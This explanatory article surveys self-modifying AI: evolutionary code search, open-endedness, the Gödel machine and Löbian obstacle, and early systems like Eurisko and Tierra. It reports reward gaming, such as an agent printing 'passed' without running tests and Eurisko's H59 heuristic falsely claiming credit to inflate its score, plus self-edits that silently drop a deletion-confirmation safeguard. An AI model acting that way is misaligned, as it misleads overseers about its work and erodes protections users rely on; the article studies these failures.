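# Self-modifying AI as open-ended evolution: how it differs from training and what it can guarantee

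## Training, evolutionary search and self-modification

Self-modifying AI systems are programs that change parts of themselves and keep those changes for later work. These parts may be source code, written instructions, stored notes, or neural network weights. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described programs that generate and test altered versions of themselves. For decades, such programs had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights. Language models eased that problem because they can read a program and propose a sensible change to it, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

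In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built agents that rewrite their own code, test the altered versions, and keep some of them as starting points for more rewriting. This process has no natural last step, whereas most AI models in everyday use came from a training run that ended with a finished model. The difference affects what anyone can guarantee about the resulting system and whether anyone can work out afterwards how it came to be the way it is.

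### An ordinary training run

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, which researchers write together as θ. Before training starts, people choose a loss: a number that is high when the network's output is far from what they want. For a language model the usual loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next in a text. People also choose an update rule. The standard one is gradient descent:

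θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old; B)

Here B is a small batch of examples, ∇L (the gradient) gives the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and η is the step size. If a weight is 2.0, the slope of the loss with respect to it is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the rule changes the weight to 1.95. A long run repeats this update many times, applying it to all the weights at once. In reinforcement learning, a reward for good behaviour replaces the loss, and the rule changes the weights to increase the reward.

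The loop in Ren and colleagues' survey ends either after a preset number of rounds or when the model has converged, meaning that further rounds hardly change it. The developer then evaluates the final model and decides whether to release it. Real development is more complicated, with several training stages in a row and periodic retraining on new data. Still, people write the loss, the update rule and the stopping condition, the run does not change them, and it produces one final set of weights to test. When the result is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, researchers call it a foundation model.

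### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search repeatedly creates variations, scores them, and selects some as the starting point for new ones. One example is AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies the task instructions, a first program, and an evaluator, which is the tests and scoring rule used to judge each version.

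The loop then runs by itself, in steps that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes. The system draws a parent program from a database and gives it to a language model, which returns a set of edits. Applying the edits creates variation by turning the parent into a child program, which an evaluator then scores. In the mathematical uses of AlphaEvolve that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) covers, the evaluator is ordinary deterministic code that runs the child and returns a number. Selection happens in the database, which ranks its programs by score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. Inheritance occurs when surviving programs become parents and pass their features to their children.

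This loop works without a gradient. A computer program doesn't have one, since changing one character may do nothing or may break everything, but anyone who can run the program can score it. The drawback is that the system has to run every candidate, including the many bad ones.

Ranking by score alone tends to fill the database with near-copies of one good program. AlphaEvolve counters this with techniques such as island models, in which separate populations evolve side by side, and MAP-Elites, which groups programs by a trait such as length and keeps the best one in each group.

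### Why keep versions that are not the best?

A hypothetical example shows what a search can lose by being too strict. Suppose a coding agent faces 100 programming tasks and its score is the number it solves. The first version can edit files only by replacing them entirely, which is clumsy.

| Version | Parent | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | starting version | 40 |
| B | A | retries a failed task once | 46 |
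| C | A | has a new tool for editing single lines, but instructions that still describe the old tool | 33 |
| D | B | retries a failed task twice | 48 |
| E | C | has instructions that fit the new tool | 57 |
| F | E | retries a failed task once | 63 |

A search that always builds on the best version so far keeps that version in use and discards any proposed replacement that scores lower. It moves from A to B to D, rejecting C because it scores 33 when the best score is 40. Getting from D to a much better agent takes two changes, adding the tool and adding the matching instructions. The tool alone lowers the score, as it did at C, and so do instructions for a tool that doesn't exist. The search therefore rejects each change and stays at 48, unless a lucky edit makes both at once.

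If the search keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier versions from which it can branch again, C remains available. When the archive holds A, B, C and D and the search picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores, the chance of picking C at the next draw is 33/167, or about 20%. Once the search has picked C and found the right instructions, it produces E, which scores 57, and then F, which scores 63. C was a stepping stone, a version from which a better one later descended, though it was not the best itself. The chain A, C, E, F is the lineage of F.

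Most low-scoring versions in an archive are bad, and every branch from one of them uses an evaluation that could have gone into refining D. Where a series of small improvements leads to the best version, the strict search finds it sooner. The case for an archive therefore depends on how often real problems resemble the example in the table. There is at least some evidence that they can. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two such dips in the lineage of its best self-editing coding agent.

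### What self-modification adds

AlphaEvolve evolves other programs, such as a scheduling rule or a mathematical construction, and a better scheduling rule does not make AlphaEvolve better at writing the next edit. In a self-modifying agent, the program being improved also writes the next edit. If version C in the table wrote the edit that led to E, it used its own new line-editing tool. A gain can therefore contribute to later gains. Damage can also affect later edits, and an agent that breaks its own ability to edit files cannot repair itself.

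Not every adjustment counts. An agent that keeps a plan in its working context for the length of one task has adapted, but the plan disappears when the task ends. Self-modification here means a change that a system makes to its own code, tools, memory, workflow or weights, and that persists. Ren and colleagues draw the same line. They describe an agent as a foundation model plus a scaffold, the code, prompts and tools around the model that make it an agent, and their list of editable parts overlaps with the one in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025). Depending on the system, the agent may change:

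- its prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task;
- its tools, such as a file editor or a search function, and the rules for calling them;
- its memory, both what it stores and how it looks things up;
- its workflow: the order of the steps, the number of attempts, the checks before it submits an answer;
- its weights, usually by an indirect route, in which the agent produces examples or feedback and a learning rule like the one above does the updating;
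- the search procedure itself, including the rule that picks parents and decides which versions stay.

Changes to the scaffold are quick, fairly easy to undo, and readable line by line. Changes to the weights take more computing and are spread across many numbers, so they are much harder to reconstruct later.

A system's fixed part is whatever the system cannot edit, which in practice often includes the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber published in 2003, can edit every component of itself.

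An agent that solves more tasks than its parent has not necessarily become better at improving itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, distinguishes gains on tasks from gains in the procedure that produces the updates, and points out that repeated optimisation alone does not establish the second kind.

### Open-endedness

People often call such systems "open-ended", which can mean little more than that they are still running. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term precisely, using a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, programs, successive versions of an agent) and an observer who watches the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts,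 and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

Novelty means that for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict will come later.

Learnability requires that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] for every T and whenever t < t′ < T. This means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict on average.

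A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns that there is only noise, and then no image is more surprising than any other. If the television keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but it fails the second condition because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight finds nothing new in them.

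By this standard, a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model the dataset, because the model eventually stops surprising that observer. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on fresh data complicates this argument. A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that learned to solve a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept producing novel behavior for about a month of training before it began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only for that period.

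The novelty condition applies to the whole future, so no finite experiment can confirm that a system meets it. Any claim that a real system is open-ended extrapolates from the period someone has observed. The definition also doesn't require the artifacts to be good. A series of agents could become steadily more surprising, and make sense in hindsight, while becoming worse at their work or more dangerous.

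### Goodhart's law and objective hacking

All of these searches follow a score that stands in for what people want. Goodhart's law describes how such stand-ins tend to fail. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

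*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. First, the measure may track the goal only loosely, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Second, hard optimisation may push into extreme cases where the old correlation no longer holds. Third, the measure may correlate with the goal without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which correlates with quality only because informative answers are long, so selecting for length produces longer answers but not better ones. Fourth, the system being optimised may manipulate the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that how bad the result is depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are common enough (a long-tailed distribution),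 pushing the measure up can actively harm the goal instead of merely ceasing to help.

Objective hacking is raising the measured score without doing what people wanted the score to measure. If an evaluator looks for the word "passed" in an agent's output, an agent that prints the word without running any tests gets full marks. Self-modification gives the agent more ways to do this, since it may be able to rewrite the code that produces the output. Placing the evaluator in the fixed part of the system stops the agent from editing the scoring rule, but it does not help when the tests are a poor sample of the real work.

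### Four things that "guarantee" may mean

Claims that self-modification is safe, sound or bound to succeed often rest on a guarantee. The term covers at least four different properties, and a system can satisfy one while violating another.

The strict search in the table guarantees that **every accepted change is an improvement** in the measured score, but it still gets stuck at 48. The archive search gives up this guarantee by accepting C, and it reaches 63. Even in the strict search, a higher measured score guarantees a real improvement only if the scores are exact. If A and B had each been tested on their own random sample of 100 tasks, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 7 points, more than the 6 points that separate them. The Gödel machine would require a proof of higher expected future reward before it changed anything.

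A guarantee that the best solution will eventually be found applies to the search as a whole, so it allows any number of bad steps along the way. It requires at least a sequence of possible edits that leads to the best version, and a nonzero chance of making each edit. The search may still take a very long time. Open-endedness does not provide this guarantee. Hughes and colleagues note that a system can keep producing novelty while leaving parts of the problem unexplored. Their example is Go, where researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a superhuman program, and that are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

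**Properties that are not scored can be lost.** Suppose version A asks for confirmation before deleting files, but E's rewritten instructions omit that step. If none of the 100 tasks involves deleting anything, E still scores 57 and all its descendants inherit the omission. A higher score is therefore no evidence that an unscored property has been kept or lost. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, a self-improvement loop could amplify the resulting misalignment from one generation to the next. Self-modification that drifts into unintended, harmful behaviour is called misevolution.

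A search can stop progressing even if every change it makes is a real improvement, because it has solved all the tasks or because the underlying model can do no better. On a test of 100 tasks, for example, the score cannot rise above 100. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

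## The Gödel machine: changing only what is proved better

The searches in the table of coding agents judge a change by running it and scoring the result. The Gödel machine requires a mathematical proof instead. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how to write formulas of arithmetic that refer to themselves.

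### What the machine starts with

The machine is a computer that runs for T time steps. Its memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t), which holds the inputs from the environment, the outputs to it, and the software. The initial software has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can use any existing method, even a mediocre one, while the other searches for proofs.

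A utility function u expresses the goal. A typical choice is

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

which is the expected total reward from the present step to the last one, given the memory s and the state of the environment Env. Here r is the reward at each step, and μ is a probability distribution over the ways the environment may react. Nobody has to know μ exactly, as long as the designers can name a set of distributions that contains it. Time that goes into searching for proofs is time not spent earning reward, so u counts the cost of the search as well.

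Proofs need premises, and the designers supply these as axioms about:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next;
- rewards and costs, including the cost of each instruction;
- the environment, where the axiom may be as weak as "it follows some computable probability distribution";
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability theory;
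- the initial contents of the memory, including the full text of the software;
- the utility function.

Software can contain a full description of itself without being circular, for the same reason that a program can print its own text. The program stores a template and fills it in with a copy of the template.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observed piece of the memory as a fact, so it cannot write an invalid line. It can also place a candidate rewriting program, *switchprog*, in a reserved part of the memory.

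The searcher divides its time by giving each technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱ·P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The step limit prevents any technique from blocking the others by running forever. The total search takes longer than the right technique alone would, by a factor on the order of 1/P(w). That factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction technique has a factor of 10²⁰. Schmidhuber's remedy is to let the machine later rewrite the searcher too, if it finds a proof that this helps.

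A checking instruction tests whether the last line of a proof has a particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, control passes to switchprog, which may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. If it is 0, the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites. When the machine has proved a target theorem and there is still time before t₁, it sets the bit to 1 and waits for t₁ to pass.

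### Switching now or searching on

The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of the present software together with everything its searcher might still find, not the value of that software if nothing ever changed.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the present software would earn 100 if left unchanged, and rewrite A would earn 110 but deletes the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will soon find a much better rewrite, B, and earn 145 in total after accounting for the search. A is better than the present software, but the target theorem for A is false because 110 is less than 145. A variant of A that keeps the searcher, so the machine can still find B later, might earn 147. The machine could adopt that variant if it found a proof of the target theorem for it.

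Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem (Theorem 4.1) makes this general. Take any utility function u that one can state formally, and a consistent axiom system 𝒜. If the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, then

utility of running this switchprog now > utility of waiting for the searcher to produce another one later

The argument is that the machine has exactly two options at t₁, to switch or to keep searching, and the second covers every alternative the searcher could ever produce, even if there are infinitely many. If one of those alternatives were worth the wait, continuing to search would have the higher utility. The target theorem would then be false, and the machine could not have proved it. Schmidhuber states the condition as consistency, but this last step requires the axioms to be true, since consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world.

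So the theorem is close to a restatement of the condition for switching, and "globally optimal" means optimal only relative to the axioms, u, and the machine's own searcher. The comparison leaves out any program that this searcher would never find or never prove useful, even though such a program may be far better. The theorem also compares expected utilities, so a justified rewrite can still turn out badly.

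Within those bounds, the machine doesn't get stuck as the strict search did at 48, because it can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware. The utility of a rewrite also includes the effects of every later rewrite it leads to. This is his answer to readers who asked what stops a good first change from allowing destructive ones later.

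### One rewrite with a proof and one without

Schmidhuber gives a simple case where a proof is easy. In a version with numbers, a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and earns reward only by pressing a lever, 1 unit for each step in which it does so. Its initial software spends the first 900,000 steps on setup, without pressing the lever. The searcher finds a switchprog that takes 10 steps to install and then presses the lever forever.

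If the machine switches at step 2,000, it earns 997,990. To prove the target theorem, it needs only an upper limit on what continuing would earn, not the exact amount. Suppose the text of the searcher implies that no other rewrite could take effect for at least 100 steps. Then, whatever the searcher finds, continuing earns at most 1 unit per step from step 2,100 on, or 997,900 in total, so switching is better.

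The coding agent's new tool for editing single lines helped once the instructions matched it. A proof that the agent should adopt the tool would need an axiom about the tasks users will bring in future, and nobody can write one that is more than a guess. It would also need a general statement about what a language model with billions of weights will do on all those tasks, and the only known way to establish that is to run the model on each of them. A programmer may well be able to prove that the tool replaces line 12 and leaves the other lines alone, but that wouldn't show that the model will use the tool sensibly. The target theorem also includes the claim that adopting this tool now is better than looking for another.

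This is why practical systems built on language models replace proof with empirical evaluation, as *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a certificate based on statistical evidence.

### Improvements that no procedure can recognise

A deeper limit prevents the Gödel machine from making some useful rewrites. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

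The same reasoning applies to "is an improvement". For any program Q, we can build a rewrite that first runs Q to its end and then behaves like some known improvement. If we ignore the delay, this rewrite is an improvement exactly when Q finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a rewrite is an improvement could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

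*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result about procedures that must accept or reject every proposed update. No such procedure can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement, because a proposal's behaviour can depend on the verdict. For example, an update could run the procedure on itself, then work badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either verdict would be wrong. A procedure can avoid both errors if the evaluation has a fixed limit and the number of proposals is finite and known, because it can then check them all, but it only certifies improvement in that limited score. The Gödel machine accepts nothing without a proof, so it misses some improvements.

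Schmidhuber is not much troubled by this. He points out that Rice's theorem is about infinite domains, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. He adds that where there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This second point answers anyone who thinks human engineers could supply the missing proofs. It is less convincing given that engineers also adopt tools without proof, because the tools did well in trials, and are often right to. Schmidhuber did something similar in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which undid a system's changes to itself unless measurements showed that reward had come in faster since.

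*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cautions that proving a rewrite raises a given utility does not prove that the agent can now decide questions that were beyond the resources available to it.

### False axioms and bad goals

Suppose the designers of the lever machine wrote an axiom that the lever always gives a reward, but it breaks after 10,000 presses. The proof is still valid, and the machine has already overwritten its searcher with a routine that keeps pressing the lever after it breaks.

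An observation can also contradict an axiom. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because a surprising event doesn't contradict a prediction that it had a small chance of happening. He also concedes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic version would have to work with statements that are only probably true.

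The machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one, which rules out a switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. But the same requirement also protects a mistake in the original function. Schmidhuber describes environments in which a machine gets the most reward by deleting most of its software and endlessly repeating one action that triggers reward.

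Goodhart's law therefore applies to the Gödel machine as well. A proof removes the sampling error from a comparison of two versions, but it does not narrow the gap between the measure and the goal. If u gives no weight to users losing files, the machine may be able to prove that it should stop asking for confirmation before deleting them, since asking takes time.

### The Löbian obstacle

The lever-pressing routine is so simple that the machine can predict everything it will do. A successor that goes on improving itself is another matter, particularly if it is more capable than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this as a problem in its own right: how can a system reason reliably about future versions that are more intelligent than it is? It can't work out their every move in advance, so it needs a general argument, and the natural one goes like this:

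1. The successor makes a change only after it has proved that the change is good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore every change that the successor makes is good.

If parent and successor both use the axiom system 𝒜, step 2 requires the parent to prove □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ, where □φ means "𝒜 proves φ". Löb's theorem (1955) states that if 𝒜 proves □φ → φ, then 𝒜 already proves φ, so the parent can meet this requirement only in cases where doing so is useless.

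Gödel showed that a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It follows that if 𝒜 proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "𝒜 proves φ", then 𝒜 proves φ. Adding "not φ" to 𝒜 as an axiom gives a system that proves that 𝒜 does not prove φ. This amounts to proving that 𝒜 together with "not φ" is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts 𝒜, which means that 𝒜 proves φ.

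The parent can therefore take step 2 only for statements it has already proved. It would have to check each of the successor's changes beforehand, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. A successor with a stronger axiom system doesn't help, because a proof that the stronger system is reliable would show that 𝒜 is reliable too.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into this obstacle.

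The obstacle doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, which only concerns rewrites for which the machine has found a proof, but it casts doubt on how many interesting rewrites have one. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher is worth the short time the change takes. But a faster searcher is valuable mostly because it will find more proofs, and the obvious argument that acting on those extra proofs will be beneficial includes step 2. This objection is informal and doesn't rule out another proof.

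One workaround is to use weaker axioms in each generation. Given a system 𝒜₀, 𝒜₁ is 𝒜₀ plus the assumption that everything 𝒜₀ proves is true, 𝒜₂ adds the same assumption about 𝒜₁, and so on. A machine that uses 𝒜₁₀ can approve a successor that uses 𝒜₉. After ten such steps, the last successor has only 𝒜₀ and cannot approve another in this way. Starting from a higher number allows more steps, but still only finitely many. Limiting the length of proofs does not solve the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

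Another way is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility. It uses several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent settles on a policy in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. Reasoning with probabilities looks like the more natural route for a machine in an uncertain world.

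### Implementations and language models

No full implementation of a Gödel machine is known, though Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber outlined a family of possible ones in 2011. Schmidhuber ends his own paper with a practical question that designers would have to answer, which is what useful theorems to supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to connect the guarantee with language models. They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which states that for any computable procedure f that turns each program into a program, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. They choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the program accordingly. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program that does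 all this to itself. They argue that, with suitable evaluation and modification steps, this program makes rewrites equivalent to those of a Gödel machine, and that global optimality therefore carries over.

If that is right, the conditions carry over along with the guarantee, and the preprint includes a proof that improvement is undecidable in general. The result applies to a formally defined class of programs, and the evidence reviewed in the preprint does not show that any current language model belongs to that class. The preprint finds only "quasi-introspection" in current models, and suggests this may be because they have incomplete access to their own workings and perform limited computation in each pass.

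*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) still requires proof, but of a more modest claim. In Amin's design, anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to a running system if they supply a proof. A small checker, which uses the proof language Lean, verifies the proof before the change takes effect. The proposer can be unreliable because only the checker has to be trustworthy.

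Her working example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rule for applying functions can be changed. One proposal lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts this change because the proof shows that it is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour without changing existing results. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numeric result, and the checker rejects it because no such proof exists.

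This guarantee doesn't cover utility, so a pointless change can pass if it breaks nothing. But it can cover something that a score misses, such as the coding agent's rule of asking before it deletes files. If somebody can state that rule formally and require every change to preserve it, a rewrite that drops the rule will have no valid proof.

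## Eurisko, Tierra and Thompson's circuit: unexpected results in earlier evolved systems

Amin's checker can protect a rule only if somebody has thought of it and stated it. Searches that judge versions by running them have often produced results nobody had thought of, and did so decades before language models could write code.

These surprises are of three kinds, and a single result can combine them. A result may be a new capability, where the evolved program or machine does the intended job by a method its makers had not considered. It may exploit a flaw in the evaluator, which is objective hacking. Or it may do the job by depending on an unnoticed feature of the environment, so it may work only where the search tested it. Repairing the evaluator removes the advantage of an exploit, and moving the result to a different environment exposes a hidden dependence.

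### Eurisko

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looks for useful concepts in a field, such as number theory or chip design, and for heuristics, which are rules of thumb about how to look. Each concept is a record with named slots. The Worth slot holds a number up to 1000 for how useful the concept has been, and another slot names its creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, the creator slots all held Lenat's name at first, but more and more of them came to hold the names of heuristics.

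Eurisko treated heuristics like any other concept, so its heuristics could alter heuristics. In one run, it had a general rule for broadening anything that had often succeeded, and it applied this rule to a heuristic called H12. It used another rule to replace AND with OR in the test of whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. The one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions became permanent, which in the terms used for today's agents means that Eurisko had modified its own search procedure.

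Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered the rules and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small missile weapons. That fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

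Part of the advantage came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship. Lenat says the program found loopholes, not principles of naval design. Whether the fleet counts as a new capability therefore depends on what its makers wanted. They wanted to win the tournament, and the fleet did, but a navy that used the same simulation to plan real ships would have got a design that exploited a flaw in the simulation.

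Eurisko wrote a heuristic called H59 early on, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat monitored H59 to find out what made it so good, and saw that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. H59 was unambiguously exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, and the damage could spread because Worth also influenced which heuristics Eurisko tended to run.

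The flaw was hard to repair because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. After this failure, he settled on a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A second strange heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. Because this heuristic was itself machine-made, it was one of the first that Eurisko removed, which Lenat attributes to luck.

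Almost all the evidence about Eurisko comes from Lenat's own account. He steered the program as it ran, deleting heuristics he considered bad and rewarding those he liked about every 12 hours of machine time. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament win and Eurisko with 40%. He also reports that Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its central control code always produced bugs. According to the LessWrong wiki, neither the code nor the technical specifications were released before Lenat's death in 2023, so for some forty years outsiders could not rerun the program to check his account.

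### Tierra

Unlike Eurisko, which had a score that a heuristic could inflate, the biologist Thomas Ray's system Tierra had no score. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer whose memory fills up with short programs that copy themselves. Ray called the programs creatures and wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself.

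Each creature has a simulated processor, and the processors take turns. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting creatures, usually older ones and ones that have caused errors. Copying randomly flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits occasionally flip elsewhere in memory too. The only selection is that types of creature that leave more copies than their rivals become common.

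The first parasites arose from a mutation that made a creature mismeasure its own length. Ray's original creature measures itself by finding a marker at its start and another at its end. It then reserves memory for a daughter and calls its copying routine, which it finds by a third marker. The end marker is 1110 and the copying routine's marker is 1100, so one flipped bit can turn the copying routine's marker into an end marker. A creature with that mutation mistakes a point near its middle for its end. It measures 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a daughter without a copying routine.

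The daughter cannot reproduce on its own. But a creature looking for the marker 1100 searches a few hundred instructions in each direction, so it may find the marker in a neighbour's code. Tierra prevents creatures from overwriting one another but lets them read and run one another's instructions. The daughter can therefore copy itself by running its neighbour's copying routine, and since it has only 45 instructions to copy, it has an advantage wherever conditions favour small creatures. Such parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions, and Ray's laptop ran 12 million in an hour.

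Ray later found a 79-instruction type that the 45-instruction parasite could not invade, and then a 51-instruction parasite that could persist alongside it. He also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. After hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, types appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, followed by 27-instruction "cheaters" that captured a processor as it passed between two such neighbours.

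Nobody wrote any of these creatures, and they had no evaluator to exploit, because reproduction was itself the selection, not a proxy for some other goal. Their behaviors count as new capabilities, though the parasites' ability also depended on the environment. If Ray had barred creatures from running one another's code, the 45-instruction type would have died out. He knew he had allowed this, and he wrote that the operating system would determine whether pairs of creatures could become parasite and host. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg go further and say that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. It is still surprising that changing a single bit was enough and that the later forms were so specific.

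A less famous creature is a clearer example of a new capability. Its type had lost the marker at its end, so it calculated its length by locating its start and a marker in its middle, subtracting one address from the other, and doubling the result.

Tierra's long runs also show that a long stable period can end abruptly. When neither large nor small creatures had a built-in advantage, creatures stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Within the next one or two million, their lengths shifted to between 400 and 800. Ray calls this evolution open-ended, but two of his communities died out after long periods, one of them when the last few creatures able to reproduce had only sterile offspring.

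### Thompson's circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a physical chip whose internal wiring depends on a string of bits that the user loads into it. The circuit's task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and give a different output for each. Engineers often evolve circuits in simulation, but Thompson measured every candidate on the chip itself (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

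The circuit could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits described its wiring. According to McDaniel's slides on the experiment, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, each generation of the search had 50 candidates. The best one passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring, with fitter candidates more likely to be parents. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a perfect solution after 5,000 generations, which means up to 250,000 candidate circuits.

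To work out how the circuit functioned, Thompson disabled the cells that were not connected to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but performance got worse. Most of the 100 cells could be held at a constant value without harm, but a few could not, even though no wiring path led from them to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to some kind of subtle electromagnetic coupling, without specifying the exact mechanism. They add that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip.

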